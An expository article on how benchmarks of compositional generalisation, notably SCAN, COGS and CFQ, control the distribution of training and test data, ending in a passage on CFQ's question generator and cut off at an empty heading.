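# Controlling the distribution of training and test data in benchmarks of compositional generalisation

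## What compositional generalisation is and how it is tested

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of parts learned separately. For example, someone who knows what "jump" means, and has learned from other verbs what "twice" does, can carry out "jump twice" the first time they hear it. Researchers in machine learning and cognitive science test whether neural networks can do the same. The question is still open. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) judge that language models remain unreliable at compositional generalisation, even though they now solve some tasks beyond human ability.

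Test results are easy to misread because a network can pass while composing very little, or fail for reasons unrelated to composition. How to interpret a result therefore depends heavily on how the training and test examples differ.

### Systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand related ones. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity, and contrasted knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A traveller can memorise any line of a phrase book without the others, and so might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, whereas a native speaker who can say one can also say the other.

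Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation is that sentences have parts. If "John" and "Mary" are both noun phrases and "loves" is a verb that takes an object, then one rule produces both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", and a speaker who knows the rule can understand both. The explanation also assumes that a word makes roughly the same contribution to the meaning of every expression in which it occurs, which Fodor and Pylyshyn called the principle of compositionality. Idioms violate this principle, so knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket".

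They used this to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. A network learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections to fit the statistics of its experience, and nothing in that process ensures that a network that masters one sentence will also master the other. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, stress that the argument claims only that a network's design does not guarantee systematic behaviour, and that a network might still behave systematically. The argument also concerned mental representations, whereas nearly all the tests that cite it observe behaviour. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, regard this gap as a source of much confusion.

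### The vocabulary of a test

Each example in these tests pairs an input with its correct output, such as the command "run twice" with the actions RUN RUN. The network learns from the examples in the training set. The researcher holds back other examples, such as "walk twice" with WALK WALK, for the test set, and the score is the share of these that the network gets right. This division of a dataset into training and test examples is called a split.

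The distribution of a set of examples is how often each kind of example occurs in it. Training and test sets match in their frequency of "thrice" if one command in ten contains the word in both, but they differ in length if one set has only short commands and the other only long ones. Randomly splitting a single pool of examples into training and test sets gives an in-distribution test set. In *COGS*, a dataset of English sentences, Kim and Linzen (2020) also included a generalisation set, which they deliberately drew from a different distribution. For instance, "hedgehog" appears as the object of a verb in the generalisation set but only as a subject in the training sentences.

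Most of the networks are sequence-to-sequence models, which turn one string of symbols into another, as a translation program turns an English sentence into a French one. In the classic design, an encoder reads the input word by word and condenses it into a list of numbers, from which a decoder produces the output symbol by symbol. Some models have also been pretrained, meaning that they were trained on other material before the test. T5, which appears often in this literature, was pretrained on a large body of text. Kim and Linzen trained their networks only on COGS, so the researchers knew every sentence that could have helped the networks on the test.

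The usual task is semantic parsing, which means translating a sentence into its logical form, a formal expression of its meaning. In COGS, the logical form of "A cat smiled" is cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), which means that there is a cat, x₁, that is the agent of a smiling event, x₂.

Researchers mostly score outputs by exact match, which counts an output as correct only if it is identical to the reference (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023, *The Validity of Evaluation Results*). If the command is "jump thrice", the answer JUMP JUMP scores zero, just as gibberish would. Exact match can also reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) trained networks to turn questions into database queries, and counted a query as wrong if it had the right clauses but in a different order or with one repeated. Such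 queries made up between 0.6 and 1.8 per cent of one test set.

### SCAN, the first worked test

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, which appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2018, brought Fodor and Pylyshyn's question to the sequence-to-sequence models of the day. Their dataset, SCAN, is a toy language of navigation commands with 13 words and 6 actions. One command and its action sequence run:

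jump opposite left and walk thrice → LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

The action sequence follows from the parts of the command. "Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, so "jump opposite left" gives LTURN LTURN JUMP. "Thrice" repeats the result of what it modifies three times, and "and" keeps the results of two phrases in the order the phrases appear ("after" would reverse them). Every command is one phrase, or two phrases joined by "and" or "after". The grammar allows 102 phrases, which makes 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands, each with one correct action sequence.

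Lake and Baroni trained 180 variants of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, and ran each variant five times on each experiment. They reported the best variant for each split and the variant that did best overall.

| Split | Training set | Test set | Best network for the split | Best network overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of all commands, at random | the other 20% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
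| Length | 16,990 commands needing up to 22 actions | 3,920 commands needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| "Turn left" | "turn left" alone, and all commands for the other actions | longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| "Jump" | "jump" alone, and all commands for the other actions | longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% | 0.08% |

The "jump" split comes closest to the thought experiment. The training data show what "jump" means by itself and what "twice", "around" and "after" do to "walk", "run" and "look". In a typical run, the network that did best overall got only two of the composed "jump" commands right, and both began with "jump and".

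The network did much better on "turn left" than on "jump", although the training data withheld the same kind of combination in both cases. Lake and Baroni attribute this to the action LTURN occurring in many training outputs, because "walk left" also requires it, whereas JUMP occurs only as the output for the bare command "jump". They also compared the network's internal representations of commands, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. "Run" had a similarity of 0.73 to "look" and 0.65 to "walk", while "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15 to its nearest neighbour. The network's representation of "jump" was not close to those of the other verbs, so what it had learned about them did not carry over to "jump".

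These are the scores of small networks from 2018, and other models have since overcome some of the failures. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues found in *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) that well-tuned models with attention, a mechanism that lets the decoder consult individual input words, generalise to some degree on SCAN. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) presents a purpose-built system that learned from randomly generated grammars and then reached 99.6 per cent on the full SCAN task, with near-perfect scores on every split.

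General-purpose models have done less well on the length split. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two pretrained language models from 2024, with seven and eight billion parameters. The models scored 12 to 23 per cent on the length split and 69 to 79 per cent on the "turn left" split, depending on the training method.

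### Why a random split cannot test composition

The commands behind the 99.8 per cent score were absent from training, but their parts were familiar, so the score is weaker evidence of composition than it seems. For example, the test command "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" was new as a whole, but Lake and Baroni counted 83 training commands that contained each half. Such repetition was almost inevitable, because the language has only 102 phrases and the training set had more than 16,700 commands.

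Shrinking the training set does not solve this problem. When Lake and Baroni trained on 2 per cent of the commands, the overall-best network still got about 54 per cent of the rest right, and with 4 per cent it got about 93. Even at 2 per cent, every phrase in the test commands also occurred in training, on average eight times. A learner that stored whole phrases and learned only how to join two of them would do very well. Keysers and colleagues found a similar overlap in their own random split of SCAN. When they ignored which verb occurs and treated pairs such as "left" and "right" as the same, every command pattern in the test set also appeared in the training set.

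In 1994 the philosopher Robert Hadley distinguished weak from strong systematicity. A learner has weak systematicity if it can process familiar words in new combinations, provided each word has already occurred in the same grammatical position. Strong systematicity requires handling words in positions where they never occurred in training. Vegner and colleagues suspect that SCAN's random split tests only weak systematicity. Baroni, in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), describes success on that split as fuzzy generalisation by similarity.

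The problem found in SCAN also affects a later method of Lake and Baroni's, in which a network is trained on many small invented languages and then has to work out a new one from a few examples. Willkomm and colleagues retrained such a network and confirmed its high score, 95.2 per cent on new queries. They then found that 178 of the 200 test languages had rules whose forms had already occurred together in training, and that only one language contained a form absent from training. The test languages were new mostly in which symbol stood for what. When Willkomm and colleagues varied the structure of the queries, accuracy fell from 98 per cent on inputs of two symbols to 65 per cent on inputs of eight, all within the range of lengths used in training.

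### Why a different test set is not enough

The test set needs to differ from the training set in a way that specifically tests composition, because almost any difference will lower a score. A network trained on SCAN will fail completely if it is tested on the same commands in French, but that failure would not show that it is bad at composition.

Fu and Liu write down conditions that exclude such cases. Let P be the primitives (the basic words with their meanings), R the rules for combining them, and C the particular pairings of primitives with rules. A compositional test then requires

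P_test ⊆ P_train,  R_test ⊆ R_train,  C_train ∩ C_test = ∅.

The test must use only basic elements that occurred in training, and it must combine them in ways that did not. The French test does not meet the first condition. SCAN's length and "jump" splits meet both, at least if whole commands count as the combinations, but each split also changes something besides the combinations.

The length split also requires longer outputs in the test than in training. A network that has never had to produce more than 22 actions may have learned to stop by then, whatever it has learned about "twice" and "around". Lake and Baroni tested this by forcing the decoder to continue until its answer had the right length. This raised the accuracy of the best network for that split from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent, but that of the overall-best network only from 13.8 to 23.6 per cent. Stopping too early therefore explained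 much of the first network's failure, but not all of it, since even with this help accuracy fell from 96 per cent at 24 actions to 23 per cent at 48. Willkomm and colleagues also found early stopping in networks trained on outputs of at most eight symbols. Given the correct first eight symbols of a longer answer, these networks stopped there with a probability of at least 0.98.

In the "jump" split, the word "jump" made up about a tenth of the examples presented in training and always appeared alone, whereas every test command combines it with other words. Lake and Baroni conceded that a network might lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, and the score does rise when training includes some composed "jump" commands. Loula, Baroni and Lake's *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) addressed this problem with new splits in which the test commands recombine words that training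 had already used in combination. For example, "jump around right" is new, but "jump", "around" and "right" have all occurred in longer commands. According to Hupkes and colleagues' *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the networks still did not learn to compose. The failure was therefore not just an artefact of "jump" appearing alone in training, though the score of 0.08 per cent on the original split does not measure composition alone.

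A comparison by Sun and colleagues shows the same problem. The pretrained T5 scored 95.0 per cent on the "jump" split but 14.1 per cent on the length split, where a plain recurrent network without pretraining scored 15.3 per cent. BART, which is also pretrained, scored 0.4 per cent on "jump". The gap between T5's two scores would be hard to explain if both splits measured one ability and nothing else.

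Lake and Baroni themselves raise the more radical objection that these failures may only confirm the textbook rule that training and test data should come from the same distribution. They reply that whether the distributions are the same depends on how the data are described. "Jump twice" is new as a combination of words, but it is also another instance of the rule translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x), which the training data illustrate many times. They add that people do generalise along such rules.

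The builder of a test must therefore choose in what respect the training and test sets should match and in what respect they should differ. Van Zee (2020), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, a Google Research post about the work of Keysers and colleagues, notes that researchers had split data by length, by sentence pattern and by withheld word, each based on an intuition about composition, and that it was unclear which split measured compositional generalisation better. To resolve this, Keysers and colleagues proposed splitting data so that the basic parts have nearly the same frequencies in both sets while the frequencies of their combinations differ as much as possible.

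## Deciding what may differ between training and test

A test of composition usually compares two scores. In Kim and Linzen's experiments on COGS, a Transformer got 96 per cent of the in-distribution test set right but only 35 per cent of the generalisation set, which contains combinations that never occurred in training. This gap shows that the network is bad at new combinations, but only if no other difference between the two test sets could have lowered the score.

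A high score is evidence of composition only if the network had no other way to find the answers. A confound is a difference between training and test, other than the one under study, that could explain the score. Controlling the data matters because every confound left in a test adds another possible explanation of its result.

### Atoms, compounds and two principles

To say what should differ, a designer needs names for the basic parts of an example and for their combinations. Keysers and colleagues call these atoms and compounds. The atoms of the question "Who directed Inception?" are the verb "direct", the name "Inception" and the pattern "Who [verb] [name]?". One of its compounds is "Who directed [name]?", which joins the verb to the pattern and leaves the name open.

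The definition becomes exact when a program generates the data from rules, as with SCAN or Keysers and colleagues' own dataset CFQ, which pairs questions, mostly about films, with database queries. An atom is then a single rule. A compound is a subgraph of the record of rules applied to generate an example, meaning some of those rules and how they connect.

Keysers and colleagues state their proposal for splitting such data as two principles:

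1. Similar atoms. Every atom in the test set also occurs in the training set, and the frequencies of atoms in the two sets are as similar as possible.
2. Different compounds. The frequencies of compounds in the two sets are as different as possible.

When the compounds differ between training and test, a network gets little help from combinations it has already seen, which makes the test demanding. The atoms should stay similar so that the result can be interpreted. Otherwise the score would also reflect how well the network copes with a changed mix of words and rules. Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, call splits that follow both principles "fair" and "compositionally challenging".

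The requirement on atoms is stricter than Fu and Liu's conditions, which only require the basic elements of the test to occur somewhere in training. SCAN's "jump" split meets those conditions, although "jump" is far more frequent in the test than in training. Keysers and colleagues measure this kind of mismatch as atom divergence, on a scale from 0 to 1. They allow at most 0.02 in their own splits, and the "jump" split has 0.08.

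Not everyone accepts these principles. Kim and Linzen require that the tested combinations never occur in training, but do not try to match the frequencies of the parts. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) notes that the field still has no standard evaluation method.

### A controlled design with four questions

Keysers and colleagues illustrate the principles with four questions:

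| Training | Test |
|---|---|
| Who directed Inception? | Who produced Inception? |
| Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger? | Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger? |

Swapping the two verbs turns the training questions into the test questions. Each verb, pattern and name occurs exactly once in each set, so the atoms match. The questions also have the same lengths, three words and five, and their database queries would use the same symbols.

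Every compound that includes a verb differs between training and test. "Who directed [name]?" occurs only in training and "Who produced [name]?" only in the test. The compounds without a verb, such as "Who [verb] Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan [verb] Goldfinger?", occur in both. The design therefore varies only what each verb combines with. A real training set would need thousands of questions, but its compounds can be compared with those in the test in the same way.

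### What goes wrong without control

Suppose the verb "edit" occurs in 1 per cent of a hypothetical benchmark's training questions but 30 per cent of its test questions, and every test question is a new combination. Two very different networks could get the same score on this test.

Network A has no trouble with new combinations, but "edit" was too rare in its training data for it to learn the verb. It gets the 30 per cent of questions with "edit" wrong and 95 per cent of the others right, so its score is 0.70 × 95 = 66.5 per cent. Network B has learned "edit" as well as any other verb and gets 95 per cent of familiar combinations right. On new combinations its accuracy falls to 70 per cent of that, so its score is also 0.70 × 95 = 66.5 per cent.

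| Test set | Network A (has not learned "edit") | Network B (poor at new combinations) |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, "edit" in 1% of questions | 94% | 95% |
| New combinations, "edit" in 30% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| New combinations, "edit" in 1% | 94% | 66.5% |

Network A does not fail at composition, but a researcher who saw only the first two rows would conclude that both networks do. The in-distribution test would not reveal this mistake, because a verb that occurs in one question in a hundred lowers network A's score by only about one point. When "edit" is equally frequent in training and test, as in the last row, the two networks' scores differ by more than 27 points.

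### The differences to check

Unequal frequency of parts, as with "edit", usually makes a model look worse at composing than it is, because designers tend to build new combinations around a word they have kept rare in training. COGS includes one exposure example for each such word, a training example that shows the word in one permitted context. When Kim and Linzen raised the number to 100, the Transformer's generalisation score rose from 35 to 63 per cent, although the tested combinations were still missing from training. Unequal frequency can also make a model look better than it is, if the test set favours parts that were more common than most in training.

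Models also score lower when test examples are longer than those in training, as SCAN's length split showed, and when they require output symbols that the model has never had to produce. COGS numbers each variable in a logical form by the position of a word in the sentence, so a longer sentence can require a number that no training output contained. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) objects that these numbers carry no meaning. Renaming a variable consistently leaves the meaning of the logical form unchanged, but exact match still counts the renamed version as wrong.

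A model will also look worse than it is if the training data do not determine the answer. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, argue that the model may then fail because of a gap in the data that no model could overcome. They call a test fair only if the training data are sufficient for the generalisation it requires. Furrer and colleagues use "fair" in a different sense.

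The four film questions would be unfair in this sense if they were the whole dataset. In the two training questions, "direct" occurs only with "Who" and "produce" only with "Did", so a learner cannot work out which part of each query comes from the verb and which from the pattern. Matching the frequencies of atoms does not prevent this. The training set must also contain the parts in enough different combinations for a learner to work out what each one contributes.

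The difficulty of the withheld items can raise or lower a score. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) reports new tests of the network that Lake and Baroni trained on many small invented languages. In many of the languages where the network could handle one version of the command "x surround y after z thrice", it failed when a different word replaced x. Two designers who each withheld only one of these versions would have reached opposite conclusions. In COGS, the Transformer got 87 per cent of the sentences right when a common noun moved from object to subject, but only 45 per cent when a proper name did. Designers can check for difficulty by training a second copy of the network with the withheld items included. If that copy still fails on them, the cause is not that the items are new.

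Exposure to test words during pretraining inflates models' scores. A researcher can withhold a word from the training set, but not from the text on which someone else has already pretrained the model. When Sun and colleagues replaced words in their datasets with ones that had not appeared in the pretraining data, the scores of pretrained models fell sharply, while those of models without pretraining did not.

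Combinations that are new only in form also inflate test scores. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small Transformers to apply sequences of functions, such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels, to short strings. Some sequences look different but have the same effect. For instance, it makes no difference whether sorting comes before or after finding the most frequent letter. Networks that had learned only from final outputs got almost nothing right when no test sequence had an equivalent in training, and roughly 80 per cent right when all of them did.

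Some confounds lower scores and others raise them, so their effects can cancel and leave a score that looks reasonable. Furrer and colleagues found that pretraining brought T5 close to a perfect score on SCAN's "jump" split but lowered its accuracy on the length split by 8.5 per cent on average. A single split that both withheld "jump" and required longer outputs would have mixed these effects, and pretraining might have seemed to make little difference.

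### Can everything else stay the same?

Some differences between training and test are unavoidable because the new combinations create them. COGS trains networks on clauses nested up to two deep, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", and tests them on clauses nested three to twelve deep. Each extra clause adds words to the sentence and symbols to the logical form, and raises the variable numbers.

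The designer can still weaken the link by changing the training set. A long sentence need not be deeply nested, so training can include long but shallow examples so that long outputs are no longer new in the test. Wu and colleagues did this by joining existing examples. The designer can handle rarity in a similar way, by withholding some combinations of a verb and using others to make up its frequency. In the four film questions, "produce" never follows "Who" in training, but it appears in the other pattern and so is as frequent in training as in the test.

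A designer must also decide what counts as a confound. Pruthi and colleagues measure how often each function occurs in each position and next to each of the other functions, and treat a change in these frequencies between training and test as a cause of failure separate from the newness of the whole sequence. In Keysers and colleagues' terms, however, a pair of neighbouring functions would be a compound, and its frequency would be part of what the test is meant to vary. Either choice is defensible, but a test of new sequences made of familiar pairs is easier than one in which the pairs are also new. The designer therefore has to specify how large the new combinations are before deciding what to hold constant.

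### Fixing, varying and measuring

A factor that the designer holds fixed cannot explain a difference in results. Keysers and colleagues held fixed the frequencies of atoms and the number of training steps. They also replaced the names in CFQ with placeholders such as "M0", so that a network would not make errors by failing to recognise names. However, results obtained this way apply only to the conditions the designer fixed. For example, if the training and test sentences are all short, the test does not measure how well a network handles long ones.

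Another option is to vary one factor at a time. *COGITAO* (2025), a framework for visual puzzles on grids, has one setting in which only the number of objects rises between training and test, from one or two to three or four. Other settings increase only the grid size, only the object size, or only the object complexity, and a last one changes all of these together.

*On the Generalization Capacity of Neural Networks During Generic Multimodal Reasoning* (Ito, Dan and colleagues, 2024) tested networks that answer questions about coloured letters on a grid, with separate splits for more irrelevant objects, new combinations and more complex instructions. The best networks coped very well with many more irrelevant objects than in training and reasonably well with new combinations, but none could handle the more complex instructions. A single test that changed all three would not have shown that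 the networks could handle the first two.

Varying one factor at a time can miss effects that appear only when several factors change together. Pruthi and colleagues found that accuracy fell as functions moved to positions where they had seldom appeared in training, and that it fell faster on tasks with many equivalent sequences. Their explanation is that equivalent sequences encourage networks to learn shortcuts that fail when the positions change. COGITAO's combined setting can reveal such joint effects, but it cannot by itself show which factors are responsible.

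When a factor can be neither fixed nor varied alone, researchers can try to measure how much it contributes. Kim and Linzen checked whether unfamiliar variable numbers caused the errors on COGS's deeply nested sentences. Only 0.5 per cent of the wrong outputs had the right structure with wrong numbers, while 90.3 per cent ended too early. They then checked the effect of length by looking at long outputs in the in-distribution test set, where the structures were familiar. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, got 68 per cent of these right, but only 2 per cent of the sentences with more deeply nested prepositional phrases. Length within the familiar range therefore cannot explain most of its failure. The Transformer got only 13 per cent of the long outputs right, which suggests that length alone was a serious problem for it.

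Such measurements are weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the factor. An unfamiliar number might disrupt the whole output, and a count of wrong numbers would miss that error because it would look structural. Wu and colleagues instead changed the notation and lengthened the training examples while keeping the meanings the same. Even basic networks then had some success on the structures they had previously failed on.

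Matching the atoms did not equalise length, so Keysers and colleagues also had to measure its effect. In their most demanding splits of CFQ, the training outputs were on average 73 to 84 per cent as long as the test outputs. Across many splits, this length ratio accounted for a share of 0.11 to 0.22 of the variation in accuracy (R²). Compound divergence, which measures from 0 to 1 how much the frequencies of compounds differ between training and test, accounted for 0.81 to 0.88. Length therefore explains much less than compound divergence does about why some splits are harder than others, although these figures do not measure how many errors length caused in any one split.

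All three methods depend on knowing what each example is made of. This limited Pruthi and colleagues when they moved from their own string functions to LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. They could keep the number of training examples constant but could no longer control the length or structure of the programs, or which operations appeared where.

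## Generating questions with a recorded structure in CFQ

To give a training set and a test set similar parts but different combinations of them, a researcher has to know which parts and combinations each example contains. Questions written by people don't include this information. Keysers and colleagues considered using ComplexWebQuestions, a set of about 35,000 questions that a program had assembled from simpler ones and people had then reworded, but judged that its structure would be hard to annotate consistently. They therefore created Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ) with a program that generates questions from rules and records which rules it applies.

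In *CompoST*, Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025) describe two other gaps in existing sets of database questions. These sets usually contain few different combinations of the same parts, and they give no way to tell whether one group of questions contains every part needed for another question. A generator can fill both gaps because it can recombine the same parts as often as the designer likes and keep track of which parts each question uses.

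### What an example contains

Freebase was a public database that stored facts as triples, each linking two things by a property, such as a director and a film. SPARQL is a language for querying databases of this kind. One CFQ question is "Did Agustin Almodovar executive produce Deadfall", and its query looks for a single triple:

`SELECT count(*) WHERE { M0 ns:film.producer.films_executive_produced M1 }`

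M0 and M1 stand for the two names, and the long term between them is Freebase's name for the property. The answer is no.

The full record for this example also includes the answer, several complexity measures, a list of the rules the generator applied and a description of how those rules connect. The list identifies the atoms of the question, and the connections identify its compounds.

### Four kinds of rule

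The generator builds an intermediate logical form between the English question and the SPARQL query. This form is close to both languages, and the network never receives it. English can express one relation in many ways, for example with "directed", "was directed by" or "director of". The shared logical form lets the designers specify only once how Freebase represents that relation.

SPARQL is also awkward to generate directly. *Simple and effective data augmentation for compositional generalization* (2024) notes that SPARQL is hard to describe with a context-free grammar, the simplest common type of grammar for nested phrases. This is because queries contain variables, and each relation accepts only certain types of things.

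CFQ uses four kinds of rule. The table gives the number of each kind in the whole generator and the number used for one short question, "Who directed [entity]?", where "[entity]" is a placeholder for a name.

| Kind of rule | What it does | Rules in CFQ | Used in "Who directed [entity]?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | produces English words or phrases together with their meaning | 211 | 10 |
| Inference | rewrites one logical form as another | 17 | 5 |
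| Resolution | turns parts of the logical form into SPARQL | 21 | 12 |
| Knowledge | supplies facts that the other rules rely on | 194 | 9 |

### From a grammar rule to a query

The generator starts with the symbol S, which stands for a complete question, and chooses at random among the grammar rules that can expand it. One rule expands S into a question that asks for a person or thing. Another splits that question into a questioning phrase and a verb phrase, and others split the verb phrase into a verb and an object. The process stops when only words and placeholders remain, in this case "who", "directed" and "[entity]".

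Each symbol carries features that keep the choices compatible. The rule for this type of question requires a verb phrase with the feature "past", so the generator can choose "directed" but not the infinitive "direct", which goes after "did".

The generator then works back up from the words and assembles their meaning. "Who" contributes the concept Person, "directed" contributes DirectingAFilm, and the placeholder contributes an entity, E1. If the generator applied only the grammar rules, the result would look like this, with some bookkeeping terms left out:

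Person ⊓ ∃(Subject, SubjectHaver).(DirectingAFilm ⊓ ∃(ObjectHaver, Object).E1)

The sign ⊓ means "and", and ∃R.X describes anything that stands in relation R to some X. The expression therefore describes a person who is the subject of an act of directing whose object is E1.

Subject and object are facts about English grammar, and Freebase has no use for them. Inference rules replace them with the help of knowledge rules. The subject of "directed" is the agent of the verb, and a knowledge rule specifies that the agent of directing a film is its film director. In the same way, the object becomes the directed film. A last inference rule removes the act of directing and links the director to the film:

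Person ⊓ ∃(FilmDirector, DirectedFilm).E1

In practice, after each grammar rule, the generator immediately applies every inference rule that fits, instead of applying them all at the end.

Resolution rules then write the query. One supplies the frame, "SELECT DISTINCT ?x0 WHERE { }", which asks for every value of the variable ?x0 that meets the conditions inside the braces. Another turns the two sides of ⊓ into two conditions. Knowledge rules provide Freebase's names for the concept Person and for the relation between a director and a film. With M0 in place of the entity, the query is:

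`SELECT DISTINCT ?x0 WHERE { ?x0 a ns:people.person . ?x0 ns:film.director.film M0 }`

The "a" in the first condition means "is a". The query asks for each person who directed M0.

The grammar stage relies heavily on random choice, but the resolution stage uses almost none, because the designers wrote its rules so that each question leads to only one query, apart from the order of the query's conditions. The generator removes this variation by sorting the conditions alphabetically and renumbering the variables.

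### The graph of rule applications

The generator produces a graph as it builds the question and query. Each node is one application of a rule, and an arrow from A to B means that the generator could not have applied B before A. In the example, the rules for "who" and "directed" do not depend on each other, so no arrow connects them. The rule that joins the questioning phrase to the verb phrase depends on both. A special node at the head of the graph connects the rules that produced the English question and its meaning to the rules that produced the query.

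One compound in this graph might combine the rule for "directed" with the rule that gives a verb an object. The same compound would appear in any longer question that uses "directed" with an object. The data split is based on counts of such compounds.

The counts are meaningful only if the same combination always produces the same piece of graph. Suppose that two inference rules, C and D, both depend on B but not on each other. A plain log of the generator's steps might list B, C, D for one question and B, D, C for another, and a program comparing the logs would count two combinations where there is only one. Keysers and colleagues prevent this by recording only the minimal dependencies, here arrows from B to C and from B to D. The generator also applies rules in a fixed order when several orders are possible.

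The graph leaves out generator operations that work the same way in every example, such as treating "X and Y" as equivalent to "Y and X". Keysers and colleagues excluded these operations because any reasonably large training set would include them.

### Why the rules are few and uniform

CFQ has 443 rules and SCAN only 38, but 443 is still a small number for the variety of questions they produce. Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020), members of the same team, present a larger set of datasets called \*-CFQ. They divide CFQ's 211 grammar rules into 157 at the leaves of the grammar, which mostly supply vocabulary, and 54 that build larger structures. Most of the variety in CFQ therefore has to come from combining rules.

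Having a small number of rules suits the two principles for splitting data. Each rule can occur in many different combinations, so a researcher can move combinations between training and test without much changing the rules' frequencies. If the designers had written a separate rule for every phrase, each rule would have been rare, and a split that separated combinations would often have left some rule out of training.

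Keysers and colleagues also required each rule to behave the same way wherever it applies, so a rule cannot contain if-then-else logic. A rule with two behaviours would be two atoms counted as one. It could be equally frequent in training and test even if the training data contained only one of its behaviours, and the measured similarity between the atom distributions would not reflect this difference. The features on grammar symbols are compatible with this requirement because they restrict where a rule can apply, not what it does.

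The generator also largely avoids ambiguity. Each name refers to exactly one entity, and the designers excluded questions with more than one possible structure, plurals with more than one reading, and wording that requires world knowledge to interpret. If a question had two reasonable readings, a network could combine its parts correctly and still fail because its output matched the reading the designers did not intend.

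### Filling in the names

The rules produce questions with placeholders instead of entity names. To fill them, the generator runs the question's query against Freebase, treating the placeholders as unknowns, and randomly picks one of the combinations of entities that satisfy it. If there are none, it discards the question as unnatural. Keysers and colleagues call this step grounding.

Grounding alone would create a new regularity: every yes/no question would have the answer yes, because the chosen names always satisfy the query. Cui, Aralikatte and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Generalization in Multilingual Semantic Parsing over Wikidata*, met this problem when they moved CFQ's questions to Wikidata, a database that is still maintained. After they repeated the grounding step, all 67,523 of their yes/no questions had the answer yes, so they had to create questions with the answer no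 separately.

The CFQ generator makes two versions of each yes/no question, one for each answer, and keeps one at random. The "no" version takes some of its names from another combination that satisfies the query, so that it still sounds plausible, or from a more general pool if that does not work. CFQ has 65,092 questions with the answer yes and 65,479 with the answer no, and the structure of a question gives little indication of its answer.

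This precaution matters mainly to researchers who use CFQ for question answering. In semantic parsing, the model outputs the query, and the queries for the "yes" and "no" versions of a question differ only in the names they contain.

Before the experiments, placeholders replace the names again. Cui and colleagues point out that this also prevents a network from learning which properties tend to go with which entities. Otherwise, a network that had often seen a particular director's name with the property for directing could guess part of the query without parsing the question. But genders and nationalities keep their Freebase codes because CFQ treats them as part of the question's pattern, so a network has to learn to translate "male" as m.05zppz.

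For semantic parsing, then, the lasting effect of grounding is to remove questions. Some of the questions it removes are natural ones that have no match in Freebase, such as "What Dutch film editor influenced a person", an example from Tsarkov and colleagues. Which questions it removes also depends on the database. When Cui and colleagues grounded the CFQ questions that they could express in Wikidata's terms, only 52.5 per cent had a match, although all of them had a match in Freebase.

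Tsarkov and colleagues skipped grounding because the Freebase server was too slow for the millions of questions they wanted. Six of 50 randomly sampled ungrounded questions sounded unnatural, against three of 50 from CFQ. These samples are too small to establish the size of the effect. In the same work, Transformers made somewhat more errors on ungrounded questions than on grounded ones, but their errors fell similarly as the training set grew. Grounding thus seems to have little influence on how Transformers learn from more data, even if it makes the questions more sensible.

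A further filter removes questions that Freebase can satisfy but that nobody would ask, such as "Was Strange Days directed by a female person whose gender is female?" The generator does not record the filtering rules, because a network can parse the remaining questions without being able to identify unnatural ones. The filter limits which combinations are available for a split, but it applies to the whole pool, so it does not by itself create a difference between training and test.

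### Choosing which questions to keep

The rules can produce infinitely many questions, and choosing rules at random gives an uneven sample in which some rules and combinations appear very often and others hardly ever. As the example with "edit" showed, such rarity can distort a test's result.

Keysers and colleagues therefore generated a large random sample and kept only part of it. They had two aims, a wide variety of rule combinations and an even spread from simple to complex questions. They measured variety by entropy,

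H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of combination k among all the combinations counted. Entropy is highest when all combinations are equally common. With only two combinations and logarithms to base 2, it is 0.47 if one makes up 90 per cent of the total, and 1 if each makes up half. The selection program adds questions step by step and tries to make the entropy as high as possible each time. To keep the calculation manageable, it counts only pieces of the graph up to a certain size.

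The program generates questions in order of increasing complexity, with a cap on the number at each level. The level rises with the number of rule applications. According to Keysers and colleagues, it corresponds roughly to the depth of the parse tree, which shows how the phrases of a sentence nest. "What did Commerzbank acquire?" is at level 10. A question at level 20 asks which costume designer of *E.T.* married the cinematographer of *Mannequin*, and one at level 50 asks whether a screenwriter's parent executive-produced, edited, directed and wrote five named films. Keysers and colleagues also set a maximum level, because the questions become less natural as they grow.

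Subsampling made rare rules and combinations more frequent and common ones less frequent, and it evened out the levels of complexity. This makes CFQ a better test but less representative of English. People rarely ask, for example, about a screenwriter's parent who had four jobs on five films. The frequencies in CFQ reflect the selection method rather than how often people use such constructions.

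### The size of the dataset

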